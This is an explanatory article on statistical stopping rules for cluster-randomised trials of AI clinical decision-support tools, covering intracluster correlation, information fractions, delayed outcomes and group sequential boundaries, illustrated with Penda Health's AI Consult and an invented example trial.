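# When to stop a cluster-randomised trial of an AI decision-support tool early, for harm or for benefit

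## What is randomised, and what stopping early means

A decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Older tools follow fixed rules, while newer ones use machine learning, including the large language models behind chatbots. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers test whether a tool helps patients by giving it to some clinicians, wards or clinics at random and withholding it from others. Sometimes the results gathered during the trial are good or bad enough to end it early. Deciding when to stop requires statistics and a judgement about how much risk to patients is acceptable for a firmer answer.

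When a clinician at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, enters a diagnosis and a prescription in the electronic record and leaves the medication field, a tool called AI Consult uses a language model to check the record in the background. It returns a colour, on average in under three seconds. Green needs no action, yellow is a note the clinician may open, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a red warning led the clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The clinician could also have acknowledged the warning and kept the prescription.

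Because she has that choice, a trial of the tool compares patients whose clinicians have it with patients whose clinicians do not, and the effect it measures includes whatever clinicians do with the warnings. In the first month of Penda's rollout, clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in only slightly fewer visits than colleagues without it, for whom the software logged warnings but did not show them. A poor result in that month could have come as easily from ignored warnings as from wrong ones. Harm can also arise indirectly, for instance when sound advice interrupts so often that clinicians stop reading it.

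Few trials of clinical AI are randomised, and fewer still are randomised by cluster, so anyone writing stopping rules for such a trial has few precedents to copy. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review covering clinical AI as a whole, includes 54 randomised trials, four of them randomised by cluster.

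### Why clinicians rather than patients

The simplest design would randomise patients, with the software showing its warnings at a random half of visits. But if a warning in the morning teaches a clinician something about antibiotics, she will apply it in the afternoon to a patient who is supposed to receive care without the tool. Trialists call this contamination. Penda's data give an idea of its size. Over the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool drew a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, so they were avoiding problems before the software flagged them. (Some of the fall may reflect more complete notes, since missing vital signs were enough to trigger a red warning.) *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), a 2025 randomised trial of the same tool, assigned clinicians rather than patients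 because of contamination.

A cluster is the group that trialists randomise as a whole, in this case all the patients of one clinician. A single clinician can be too small a unit when colleagues share patients. The protocol *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* concerns messages to general practitioners, most of whom share patients with partners. A doctor who did not receive the messages would have read the reports of a partner who did, so the investigators randomised groups of usually two or three doctors who treat the same patients. Randomising whole wards or clinics further limits the spread of advice to the control group, but leaves fewer units to randomise.

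Some advice still reaches clinicians without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues could not fully prevent Penda's clinicians from exchanging ideas in shared clinics, and expected any remaining contamination to pull the result towards no difference, hiding some of the benefit. Contamination would hide harm in the same way. If clinicians pick up a bad habit from the tool and it spreads to colleagues, both arms of the trial (the groups with and without the tool) get worse, and the difference between them stays small.

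Easter, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster randomized trials of individual-level interventions were at high risk of bias*, argue that contamination is unlikely to justify randomising clusters where researchers could feasibly randomise individuals. They worry that staff who know which arm a clinician belongs to may enrol different patients in each. In mental health trials, according to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, about one in eight control patients typically received the treatment under test. If that weakens the measured effect by an eighth, a trial needs about 31% more patients to compensate, because the required number is multiplied by 1/(7/8)². Randomising clusters can easily require a larger increase than that.

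Researchers have tested AI tools by randomising patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), includes a trial of a sepsis alert in 598 emergency patients. A sepsis alert probably teaches the clinician little that would carry over to the next patient. Written advice on diagnosis and prescribing across the whole of primary care is closer to teaching. If clinicians apply that advice to control patients too, the difference between the groups shrinks, and enrolling more patients only measures the weakened effect more precisely. The case for randomising clinicians therefore seems good for tools like AI Consult.

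### What clustering costs

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because they share that clinician's habits and often a neighbourhood. The ninetieth patient of one clinician therefore adds less information than the first patient of another. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how strong the resemblance is. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters rather than between patients within them. At zero, it makes no difference which clinician a patient sees; at one, all patients of a clinician have the same outcome. From the ICC and the number of patients per cluster, m, comes the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimated effect:

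design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of 20 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so a cluster-randomised trial needs almost twice as many people as one that randomises individuals.

*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* stresses that even much smaller ICCs matter when clusters are large. With 90 patients per clinician, an ICC of 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.0056, or 1.5. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome on average, this ICC means that the underlying risk varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. One clinician's patients might have a risk of 1% and another's 3%.

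### The example trial

These figures also define an invented trial, the "example trial". It has 100 clinicians, 50 with the tool and 50 without. Each treats 90 patients, so there are 4,500 patients per arm. Without the tool, 2% of patients have a bad outcome, or about 90 in the control arm. The investigators hope the tool will halve the risk to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial with the same risks, the same design effect of 1.5 and about the same number of clinicians and patients. The ICC of 0.0056 is calculated from their design effect and clusters of 90. Because of the clustering, 4,500 patients per arm provide as much information as 3,000 would in a trial that randomised individuals.

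Suppose the example trial runs to its end, and 120 patients in the tool arm have a bad outcome against 90 in the control arm. The risks are 2.67% and 2.00%, a difference of 0.67 percentage points towards harm. To judge whether chance could explain it, an analyst needs the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference. With p₁ and p₀ for the two risks and n for the patients per arm,

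standard error = √( design effect × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n )

which comes to 0.39 points. The z statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, here 1.71. By convention a result is statistically significant when z passes 1.96 in either direction, because a tool with no effect would produce so large a value by chance in only 5% of trials. So 1.71 towards harm falls short. An analyst who forgot the clustering would get a standard error of 0.32 and a z of 2.1, and would report that the tool harms patients.

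The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.10 to +1.43 points. This is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, from one fewer bad outcome per 1,000 patients to 14 more. Most of that range represents harm, so a committee would be wrong to take "not significant" to mean "safe".

A type I error is finding a difference where none exists. The 5% risk of this error is split equally between false findings of benefit and of harm, so a tool with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful at the end of the trial. A type II error is failing to find a difference that does exist, and power is the chance of avoiding it. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% power and allowed for losing touch with a tenth of the patients. With complete follow-up, the usual normal approximation gives the example trial about 89% power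 to detect a fall in risk from 2% to 1%, but only about 70% power to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, because chance variation grows as bad outcomes become more common. A trial sized to show a benefit is therefore less likely to detect a harm of the same size, even without a stopping rule. All these error rates assume a single analysis at the planned end.

### Three reasons to stop, and who decides

An interim look is an analysis of the accumulating results before the planned end of the trial. The trial may then stop for benefit, if patients do so much better with the tool that withholding it from the control arm becomes hard to defend; for harm, if they do worse with it; or for futility, if the trial has a low chance of showing a benefit by continuing. If the example trial had 45 bad outcomes in each arm halfway through, there would be no sign of harm, but the hoped-for halving of the risk would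 look unlikely.

Futility and harm are easy to confuse because clinics are unlikely to adopt the tool after either, but a tool that leaves outcomes unchanged may still be worth having if it saves time or money. A trial whose results are trending towards harm will also usually look futile first, because a few extra bad outcomes are enough to make it unlikely to show benefit. If the investigators stop the trial at that point, they may never learn whether the tool was hurting patients, which is a serious gap when other clinics already use it.

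In practice, trials that stop early most often do so for futility. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to flexible trial designs, cites a review of 68 trials in leading medical journals that had planned for early stopping. Of these, 46 stopped early, 28 for futility and 10 for benefit. The other eight stopped for reasons that included safety, poor recruitment, money and outside information, so at most eight stopped for harm. We can't tell from these counts whether harm was rare or the trials had too little power to show it.

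An independent data monitoring committee, rather than the people running the trial, normally judges these results. It sees the interim results by arm and recommends continuing, changing, pausing or stopping the trial. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the committee could recommend a change to the protocol, a temporary suspension or termination. The investigators and the sponsor then decide. Keeping the interim results secret is especially important when the treatment is software on the clinician's screen, because clinicians know whether they have the tool, and a rumour that it was doing badly would change how they used it.

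According to EQUATOR Network's *16b. Interim analyses and stopping criteria*, guidance on the CONSORT 2025 checklist for reporting trials, some researchers regard statistical stopping rules as an aid to the committee's decision and others as a definitive stopping point. Statisticians usually calculate a rule's error rates on the assumption that the committee will follow it, so the true rates will differ somewhat if the committee treats the rule as advice.

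### What stops when a trial stops

Ending enrolment in a drug trial stops new patients from receiving the experimental drug, but in a trial of a decision-support tool it only stops new patients from entering the analysis. The tool stays on the clinicians' screens and keeps showing warnings for everyone they treat. Even while a trial is running, it does not count every patient the tool affects. Korom and colleagues had 52,409 eligible visits but could include only the 40,745 in which patients had agreed to the general consent form, and the software presumably ran in the others as well. If a trial is stopped for harm, ending enrolment protects nobody and cuts off the data that would show how bad the harm is.

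Switching the tool off in the trial is a separate step, and technically an easy one. AI Consult already had the silent mode that Penda used for its control group. A committee that saw a worrying group of cases could ask the investigators to hide the warnings for two weeks, review the cases, and restore the warnings if nothing was wrong. Clinicians would still keep what they had learned from the tool, good or bad. Outcomes for patients already seen also keep arriving after the decision, for two weeks in the Kenyan trial, so the evidence can still change. If the trial stops for benefit, the control arm receives the tool. In a stepped-wedge rollout, every cluster gets the tool anyway, at a randomly assigned time.

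The committee cannot withdraw the tool from clinics outside the trial. A vendor, a health service or a regulator has to do that, and a regulator may decide that the tool is outside its scope. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided this about AI Consult. If the trial had found harm, the people running other clinics with similar tools would probably have had to decide whether to withdraw them.

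## How much a cluster trial knows at an interim look

At an interim look, the committee sees the difference between the arms and its standard error. Statisticians call the precision of that difference its information, defined as one divided by the squared standard error. The information fraction is the information at a look divided by the information planned for the end of the trial, and many stopping rules use it to set how strong the evidence must be at that look. When a trial randomises individual patients and measures each of them once, the fraction is roughly the share of planned patients whose outcomes are in. In a cluster trial, that share can be very different from the information fraction.

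### Why extra clinicians tell more than extra patients

The average outcome of one clinician's m patients differs from the true risk in her arm for two reasons. She may be better or worse than the typical clinician, and her patients may happen to do well or badly. If σ² is the total variance of the outcome, the first source contributes ICC × σ², however many patients she sees. The second contributes (1 − ICC) × σ² / m, which shrinks as she sees more. Together they give

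variance of one clinician's average = σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC] / m

where the expression in square brackets is the design effect. Averaging over k clinicians divides this variance by k, and inverting the result gives

information ∝ k × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The difference between two arm means has a larger variance than the mean of one arm, but the two variances differ by a constant factor, which cancels out of the information fraction.

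Doubling the number of clinicians doubles the information, but doubling the number of patients per clinician less than doubles it, because both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction increase. The information from k clinicians can therefore never exceed k / ICC. With the example trial's ICC of 0.0056, one clinician's patients can never count for more than about 179 independent patients, and the first 90 count for 60. With an ICC of 0.05, the limit is only 20, and the first 100 patients count for almost 17.

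A cluster trial's precision can almost stop improving as data accumulate. In *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials*, Hemming, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculated how precisely a real trial in 80 maternity facilities would measure the risk of its main outcome. If the risk is 2% and the ICC 0.01, the 95% confidence interval is 1.66% to 2.34% after the first 46,080 births. After 165,120 births, more than three times as many, it is still 1.68% to 2.32%.

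The formula assumes that two patients of the same clinician are equally similar whether she saw them a day or a year apart. If the similarity fades with time, later patients add somewhat more information than the formula predicts. This probably matters little over the few months of the example trial.

### Clusters that join in turn, and clusters that all start together

If the clinicians in the example trial join in batches, and each batch completes its 90 patients per clinician before the next begins, the trial has a third of its information after a third of its patients, because every batch adds new clinicians. If all 100 clinicians instead start on the same day, which is easy to arrange when the treatment is a setting in the record software, the first third of the patients come from all 100 clinicians and provide more than a third of the information.

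| Patients per clinician | Share of patients | Equivalent independent patients per clinician | Information fraction | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 9.5 | 16% | 0.91 |
| 30 | 33% | 25.8 | 43% | 0.55 |
| 60 | 67% | 45.1 | 75% | 0.42 |
| 90 | 100% | 60.1 | 100% | 0.36 |

The standard errors assume a risk of 2% in both arms. At the first look, each arm has only about 10 bad outcomes. A difference has to reach 1.8 percentage points, which would nearly double the risk, to be statistically significant even by the ordinary standard for a single analysis.

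A higher ICC widens the gap between the share of information gathered and the share of patients recruited. With an ICC of 0.05 and 100 patients per cluster, half the patients in each cluster give about 86% of the information, and the second half of the trial narrows the confidence interval by only 7%. That is a weak reason to keep patients on a tool that might be harming them. Investigators who expect such an ICC would do better to plan for more clusters with fewer patients in each.

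Shen (2024), in *Bayesian statistical methods for realizing personalized medicine*, compared the two ways of enrolling physicians for a planned trial of a machine-learning tool that ranks depression treatments. The simulated trials had 20 to 60 physicians per arm and 8 or 16 patients per physician. With the same threshold for declaring benefit, the two designs had similar power, but starting all physicians together produced fewer false positives. The correlation between the z statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the earlier look's information to the later look's. When much of the final information is already available at the early look, the two results tend to be similar, so the second look is less likely to add a false positive. Shen recommended starting all physicians together, with a single interim look, unless physicians are slow to join.

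Real trials fall somewhere in between, with clinicians starting over several weeks and some much busier than others. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, guidance on trials in which every cluster uses both treatments in turn, reports finding little methodological advice on interim analyses and notes that a staggered start changes what such an analysis has to account for.

Many trials still schedule their interim looks by patient count. *STIMULATE-ICP*, a cluster trial of care for long Covid, plans looks after 1,200 patients and then after every 600, with a final analysis at 4,520. Using patient counts does little harm in that trial, because the protocol requires a p-value below 0.001 at every interim look, however much information has been collected. It would matter more under error spending, which divides the permitted chance of a false finding among the looks according to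 the information fraction. Patient counts understate the information in a cluster trial whose clusters all start together. According to Shoben, Rudser and Emerson, in *Estimates of Information Growth in Longitudinal Clinical Trials*, they overstate it when a trial measures each patient repeatedly and studies the change over time.

### When the ICC is a guess

Every fraction in the table depends on an ICC of 0.0056, which the investigators of a real trial would have had to guess. If the true value were 0.02, clinicians' risks would vary around an average of 2% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a wide but possible spread. After 30 patients per clinician, the investigators would believe they had 43% of the planned information but would actually have 32%. At the end of the trial they would have 54% of the planned information. Their power would be about 65% instead of 89% to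 detect a halving of the risk, and about 45% instead of 70% to detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

Errors of this size are easy to make. In *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Yang, Diniz and colleagues (2025) call power calculations extremely sensitive to the assumed ICC. For an outcome with a 2% risk in the maternity trial, Hemming and colleagues calculated that 90% power would require 26 facilities if the ICC were 0.001 and 132 if it were 0.05.

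The analyst can avoid part of the problem by taking the information from the data. *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* describes this approach for outcomes that arrive with a delay. The investigators first work out the information they need by the end:

maximum information = [(z for the significance level + z for the power) / effect]² × inflation factor

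The maximum information includes an inflation factor slightly above one, which makes up for the power lost to repeated looks. At each look, the analyst divides the current information, which is one over the squared standard error, by this maximum to get the fraction collected so far. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power to detect a difference of one percentage point, the standard error has to fall to 1 / (1.96 + 0.84), or about 0.36 points, and a little lower with the inflation factor. If the ICC is higher than expected, the standard error falls more slowly than planned.

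But an estimated standard error can also be wrong, because it includes an estimate of how much clinicians vary. Sarkodie, Wason and Grayling (2024), in *A hybrid approach to sample size re-estimation in cluster randomized trials*, use an approximate formula for the variance of an estimated ICC from C clusters of m patients:

variance of the estimated ICC ≈ 2 × (1 − ICC)² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]² / [m × (m − 1) × C]

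The formula, applied to all 100 clinicians in the example trial, gives a standard error of 0.016 at the first look, almost three times the ICC. The standard error falls to 0.0055 at the second look, as large as the ICC, and is still 0.0024 at the end. The formula is for normally distributed outcomes, so these standard errors are probably too low for a rare yes-or-no outcome.

The ICC estimate at the second look would therefore be zero or negative about one time in six. Statistical software commonly sets a negative estimate to zero, and the analysis then ignores the clustering. The resulting standard error is 7% too small, so a z statistic that should be 1.96 comes out as 2.11. This error is modest because, with only 30 patients per clinician, the design effect is still close to one. Errors in the ICC affect forecasts much more. An estimate of 0.0165, two standard errors above the true value,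 would imply a design effect of about 2.5 at the end of the trial instead of 1.5. A committee can therefore trust the current z more than a projection of the trial's final information.

The estimated information may fall from one look to the next. If the ICC estimate is zero after 30 patients per clinician and 0.02 after 60, the information per clinician appears to drop from the equivalent of 30 independent patients to 27.5. *More data less information* (2017) finds that true information can also fall in trials that measure each patient repeatedly, most often when patients enrol quickly relative to their follow-up. To handle the apparent drop in a cluster trial, a sensible protocol would fix the planned information in advance and never take back error already spent.

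### Few clusters and strict thresholds

The threshold of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which assumes that the standard error is known. An analyst who has estimated it should use the t distribution, whose thicker tails require a larger z. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of data behind the estimated variance. For a comparison of two randomised groups of clusters, *Sample Size Determination for Win Statistics in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Fang, Cao and Li, 2026) uses the number of clusters minus two, regardless of the number of patients.

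The significance threshold for a two-sided 5% test rises from 1.96 to only 1.98 with 100 clinicians (98 degrees of freedom), but to 2.31 with 10 clinicians (8 degrees of freedom). Using 1.96 with 10 clinicians gives a false positive rate of 8.6% instead of 5%. For this reason, *Constrained randomization and statistical inference for multi-arm parallel cluster randomized controlled trials* (2021) leaves the z-test out of its simulations with five clusters per arm and compares t-tests, F-tests and randomisation tests.

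The problem is worse at interim looks, because the threshold for stopping is usually stricter and the normal and t distributions differ most in the tails. Under the normal distribution, a two-sided p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a z of 3.29. With 8 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a value that large in 1.1% of trials, eleven times as often as intended, and the correct threshold is 5.04. A trial whose clusters join in turn has the fewest clusters at its first look, when the rule is likely to be strictest. If all the clinicians start together, the trial has its full 98 degrees of freedom from the beginning, which is another reason to prefer that design.

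Hemming and colleagues suggest that small-sample corrections may become necessary below about 40 clusters. In *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, Grayling, Wason and Mander (2017) simulated trials with interim looks and found that replacing normal with t thresholds, one such correction, helped less than switching from ordinary to restricted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variation between clusters because it treats the averages as known, although the analyst has estimated them from the same data. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects for this. However, Grayling and colleagues calculated their degrees of freedom from the number of measurements, which was in the hundreds even with four hospitals, so their t thresholds were bound to be close to the normal ones. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against using the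 t correction in a trial that compares separate groups of clinicians.

In the example trial, the analyst can more simply calculate the share of each clinician's patients who had a bad outcome, then use a t-test to compare the 50 shares in one arm with the 50 in the other. The scatter of these shares already includes both sources of variation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the ICC. This method loses some precision if some clinicians see far more patients than others, because it gives a clinician with 20 patients as much weight as one with 200.

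### Changing the sample size during the trial

If an interim look suggests that the ICC is higher than assumed, the investigators can enlarge the trial through sample size re-estimation. They treat the first part of the trial as a pilot, estimate the variation from it and recalculate how many patients or clusters they need. They usually do this without separating the arms, because changing the size in response to the observed benefit or harm would distort the error rates more.

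The main options for re-estimating the sample size are to add clusters or to recruit more people in each cluster. Lake, Kammann and colleagues (2002), in *Sample size re-estimation in cluster randomization trials*, studied the first option in trials that randomise families and recruit them over time. van Schie and Moerbeek (2014), in *Re-estimating sample size in cluster randomised trials with active recruitment within clusters*, studied the second, for trials where the number of clusters is limited. Both papers tested their methods in simulations. Lafontant, McCabe and colleagues, in *Interim Reassessment of Sample Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, conclude that both methods inflate the type I error only minimally and bring the power close to its target. They also report a recommendation to re-estimate between 25% and 75% of planned enrolment.

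The information formula shows that adding clinicians restores lost information with fewer patients than adding patients per clinician. Suppose the ICC in the example trial is 0.01 instead of 0.0056. The investigators can restore the planned information by using 126 clinicians with 90 patients each, or by keeping the 100 clinicians and raising their patients to 149 each. The second option takes about 3,600 more patients than the first. If the ICC is 0.02, they need 186 clinicians with 90 patients each. Adding patients to the original 100 clinicians cannot restore the planned information, because each clinician can contribute at most 50 independent patients' worth and the plan requires 60. A clinic network that has already enrolled all its clinicians would then have to accept a weaker trial or find another network.

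The re-estimated number of clusters is also very uncertain. Sarkodie and colleagues simulated a trial that needed 68 clusters and re-estimated its size after 26 clusters of 17 people. The re-estimates were right on average, but only about 28% came within 10% of the correct number, while 39% were too small and 33% too large. When the treatment worked, re-estimating without regard to trial arm gave 75 clusters on average, because this approach includes the treatment effect in the variation between clusters. Combining the interim estimate with a vague prior (a distribution expressing the investigators' earlier beliefs about the ICC) raised the share within 10% to 37%. A confident prior raised it to nearly 100%, but only when its mean equalled the true ICC, and with a prior that confident the interim data hardly affect the result.

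FM-TIPS, a trial of electrical nerve stimulation for fibromyalgia, illustrates this uncertainty. According to Lafontant and colleagues, the investigators had planned for an ICC of up to 0.14. With outcomes from 144 patients, they estimated it at 0.05, with a standard error of 0.07, and reduced the target from 600 patients to 450. They calculated that the trial would still have 78% power if the ICC were 0.12, one standard error above the estimate. But the data were also compatible with 0.14 and higher values. Cutting the size on such evidence seems unwise for a trial that is also supposed to detect harm, since such a trial often has less power to detect harm than benefit from the start.

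Enlarging a trial is easier to defend. In *Adaptive design of cluster randomised trials*, Grayling (2018) simulated a four-hospital trial whose true variances were twice the assumed ones. Power was 69% with a fixed sample size and 88% when the sample size was re-estimated, against a target of 90%. Hemming and colleagues are more sceptical about whether investigators can act on a re-estimated sample size. Funding and the supply of clusters often limit how far a trial can grow, and investigators are reluctant to shrink a trial when the effect they hoped for may have been too optimistic.

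Grayling and colleagues argue that investigators with little confidence in their assumed variances should re-estimate the sample size and not use stopping rules of the kind the paper proposes. That advice is reasonable if the only aim of stopping early is to save time and money. But if the tool might injure patients, the committee has to look at outcomes however uncertain the ICC is. A t-test on clinicians' averages lets it do so without a good guess at the ICC.

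### Results that arrive late

So far we have assumed that a look includes the outcome of every patient enrolled by that date. In the example trial, as in the Kenyan one, it takes 14 days to learn a patient's outcome. At about 800 patients a week, roughly the Kenyan rate, clinicians enrol about 1,600 more patients before the last outcome for a look arrives. Cleaning the data and convening the committee might take another two weeks, during which they would enrol about 1,600 more.

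The benefit of stopping early is largely the patients whom the trial no longer has to enrol. With N patients planned, n included in the look, r enrolled per week and a delay of d weeks, stopping saves N − n − r × d patients instead of N − n. For the example trial's 9,000 patients:

| Patients per clinician at the look | Saved with no delay | Saved after 2 weeks | Saved after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
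| 10 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 4,800 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 4,400 | 2,800 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 0 |

A delay removes most of the saving when r × d is more than half of the patients still to come. At the third look, the two weeks of follow-up are enough to do this. With a four-week delay, enrolment ends before the committee can meet, so the look could only bring forward the final result. The same delay also removes more than half of the saving at the second look. Delays this short would be trivial in a three-year drug trial, but they are serious here because the trial enrols for only about 11 weeks.

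The delay also exposes more patients to any harm from the tool. If the tool raises the risk from 2% to 3%, the 1,500 patients in the tool arm at the second look include about 15 extra bad outcomes. Another 1,600 patients receive care with the tool over the next four weeks, which adds about 16 more. So more than half of the extra bad outcomes before the decision would be in patients the committee could not yet count.

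Investigators can reduce the delay by cleaning data continuously and scheduling the committee in advance. They can also slow enrolment. If the clinicians joined in three equal batches, about 270 patients would enrol per week, and only about 530 during the two weeks of follow-up. However, the trial would take about 34 weeks and lose the advantage of an early start in all clusters. Investigators could instead pause at each look. *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* suggests a short pause between trial periods, because clusters otherwise begin collecting the next period's data before the analysis is ready. During such a pause the investigators would also have to hide the warnings.

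It is safer to include only patients who enrolled at least 14 days before the cut-off and to leave out later patients even if their outcomes have arrived, although including them would shorten the wait. A clinic may hear about a hospital admission on the third day but confirm a recovery only on the fourteenth, so early reports can exaggerate the risk, and can exaggerate it more in one arm if that arm reports faster.

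The patients who enrolled during the wait provide further evidence, which statisticians call overrun. At the second look in the example trial, the 1,600 patients enrolled during the two weeks of follow-up raise the information fraction from 43% to 61% once their outcomes arrive. Suppose the committee saw a z of 3 towards harm and recommended stopping. If the tool is harmless, the updated z will be about 2.5 on average. If the true harm equals the estimate, it will be about 3.6 on average. Before the first look, the investigators should specify in the protocol how they will report both results and whether a weaker updated result can reopen the decision.

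## Why repeated looks mislead, and the boundaries that correct for them

The 5% chance of a false finding holds only for a single analysis. A committee that looks several times and stops the first time z passes 1.96 has a higher chance of a false finding, because each look is another opportunity for one. In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly this chance grows. It is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 12.6% with four, 19.3% with ten and 32% with fifty. With unlimited looks, the committee would eventually find a "significant" effect even if the tool had none.

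The error grows more slowly than it would if the looks were independent, because each look includes all the earlier data. A z that is unremarkable at one look will probably be unremarkable at the next. Four independent looks would give an error of 18.5%. In the example trial, with looks after 10, 30, 60 and 90 patients per clinician, the error is about 13%. This is slightly more than with equally spaced looks, because the first two looks share less of their information.

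According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson later explained the problem to non-mathematicians with two simple tables. One showed the inflated error, and the other gave the stricter threshold that brings it back to 5%.

### Three boundaries

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of looks, which for four looks means a threshold of 2.50. This is stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between looks. Group sequential methods take the overlap into account. The best-known boundaries, for four looks and an overall two-sided error of 5%, are:

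| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 4.05 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 2.86 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.02 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and then falls, with the threshold at look k of K planned looks proportional to √(K/k). In their original form, both assume that investigators fix the number of looks in advance and that each look adds the same amount of information.

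The Haybittle–Peto rule requires a very small p-value at every interim look, here 0.001, and then tests the final result almost as if nobody had looked before. The overall error is then about 5.1%. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, use an interim z-score threshold of 3.5 instead. The rule is attractive for a cluster trial whose investigators don't trust their guess at the ICC, because the interim threshold doesn't depend on the information fraction. Hemming and colleagues chose it for E-MOTIVE, the maternity trial in 80 facilities, but noted that nobody had validated it in cluster trials.

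Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but requires a larger maximum sample size. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives figures for three looks and 90% power. Compared with a trial without interim looks, the maximum information needed is 15% higher with Pocock's boundary and less than 2% higher with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the treatment works as hoped, a trial using Pocock's boundary stops, on average, after collecting 72% of the information needed without interim looks, compared with 80% for O'Brien–Fleming. In a cluster-randomised trial that keeps the same clusters, getting 15% more information takes more than 15% more patients. The example trial, with its 100 clinicians, would need about 112 patients from each instead of 90, an increase of 24%.

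In a Pocock trial with four looks, a final z of 2.2 is not significant, although it would have been if nobody had looked earlier, and clinicians find this hard to accept.

I think a strict early boundary for benefit is even more justified than usual in trials of decision-support tools. DeMets and Lan observe that the first patients in a trial are not always representative of later ones. Clinicians are also still learning how to use a new tool in its first weeks, as they were in Penda's first month. A large early benefit may therefore be real but still give the committee little evidence of how the tool will work six months later.

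### Spending the error as information arrives

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial of the late 1970s and early 1980s showed the problem with fixed schedules. Its committee had planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth, the z-statistic for mortality was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. But the committee had met on calendar dates, so the looks had not added equal amounts of information, and statisticians asked what the boundary would have been if the committee had called an extra meeting. Lan and DeMets developed error spending in response.

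The method needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how much of the permitted error the trial may have used up by the time it has collected a fraction t of its information. A common choice imitates O'Brien and Fleming. For a 2.5% chance of a false finding of benefit, it is

error spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At t = 1 the formula gives 2.5%, so the trial spends its whole allowance by the end.

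At each look, the analyst calculates t, finds the cumulative error allowed at that point, and subtracts the error used at earlier looks to get the error available now. The threshold is set so that, if the tool had no effect, the probability of z crossing a threshold for the first time at this look would equal the available error. Standard software finds this threshold by numerical integration over the joint distribution of the z statistics.

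In the example trial, the second look comes at t = 0.43. The formula allows a total false-positive probability of 0.063% by then, and the first look used almost none of it, so the threshold is 3.23. By the third look the total allowed is 0.97%, which leaves 0.91% for that look and gives a threshold of 2.35. The last two columns show what happens if the analyst uses the share of patients instead of the information fraction.

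| Patients per clinician | Information fraction | Cumulative error | Threshold z | Share of patients | Threshold from patient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | almost 0 | 5.51 | 11% | 6.62 |
| 30 | 43% | 0.06% | 3.23 | 33% | 3.71 |
| 60 | 75% | 0.97% | 2.35 | 67% | 2.51 |
| 90 | 100% | 2.50% | 2.01 | 100% | 1.99 |

Using patient counts to set the thresholds keeps the overall chance of a false finding here at about 2.4%, slightly below the target, but the trial tends to stop later. If the tool halves the risk, the trial has a 13% chance of stopping at the second look with the correct thresholds and a 5% chance with those based on patient counts. By the third look, the chances are 66% and 60%. The difference is modest with an ICC of 0.0056, but it grows with the ICC.

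At the first look, no result could end the trial for benefit under the O'Brien–Fleming or Haybittle–Peto rules. Even if about 10 patients in the control arm and none in the tool arm had a bad outcome, z would be only about 3.1, which is below both thresholds. That look is therefore useful only for detecting harm and problems with the data.

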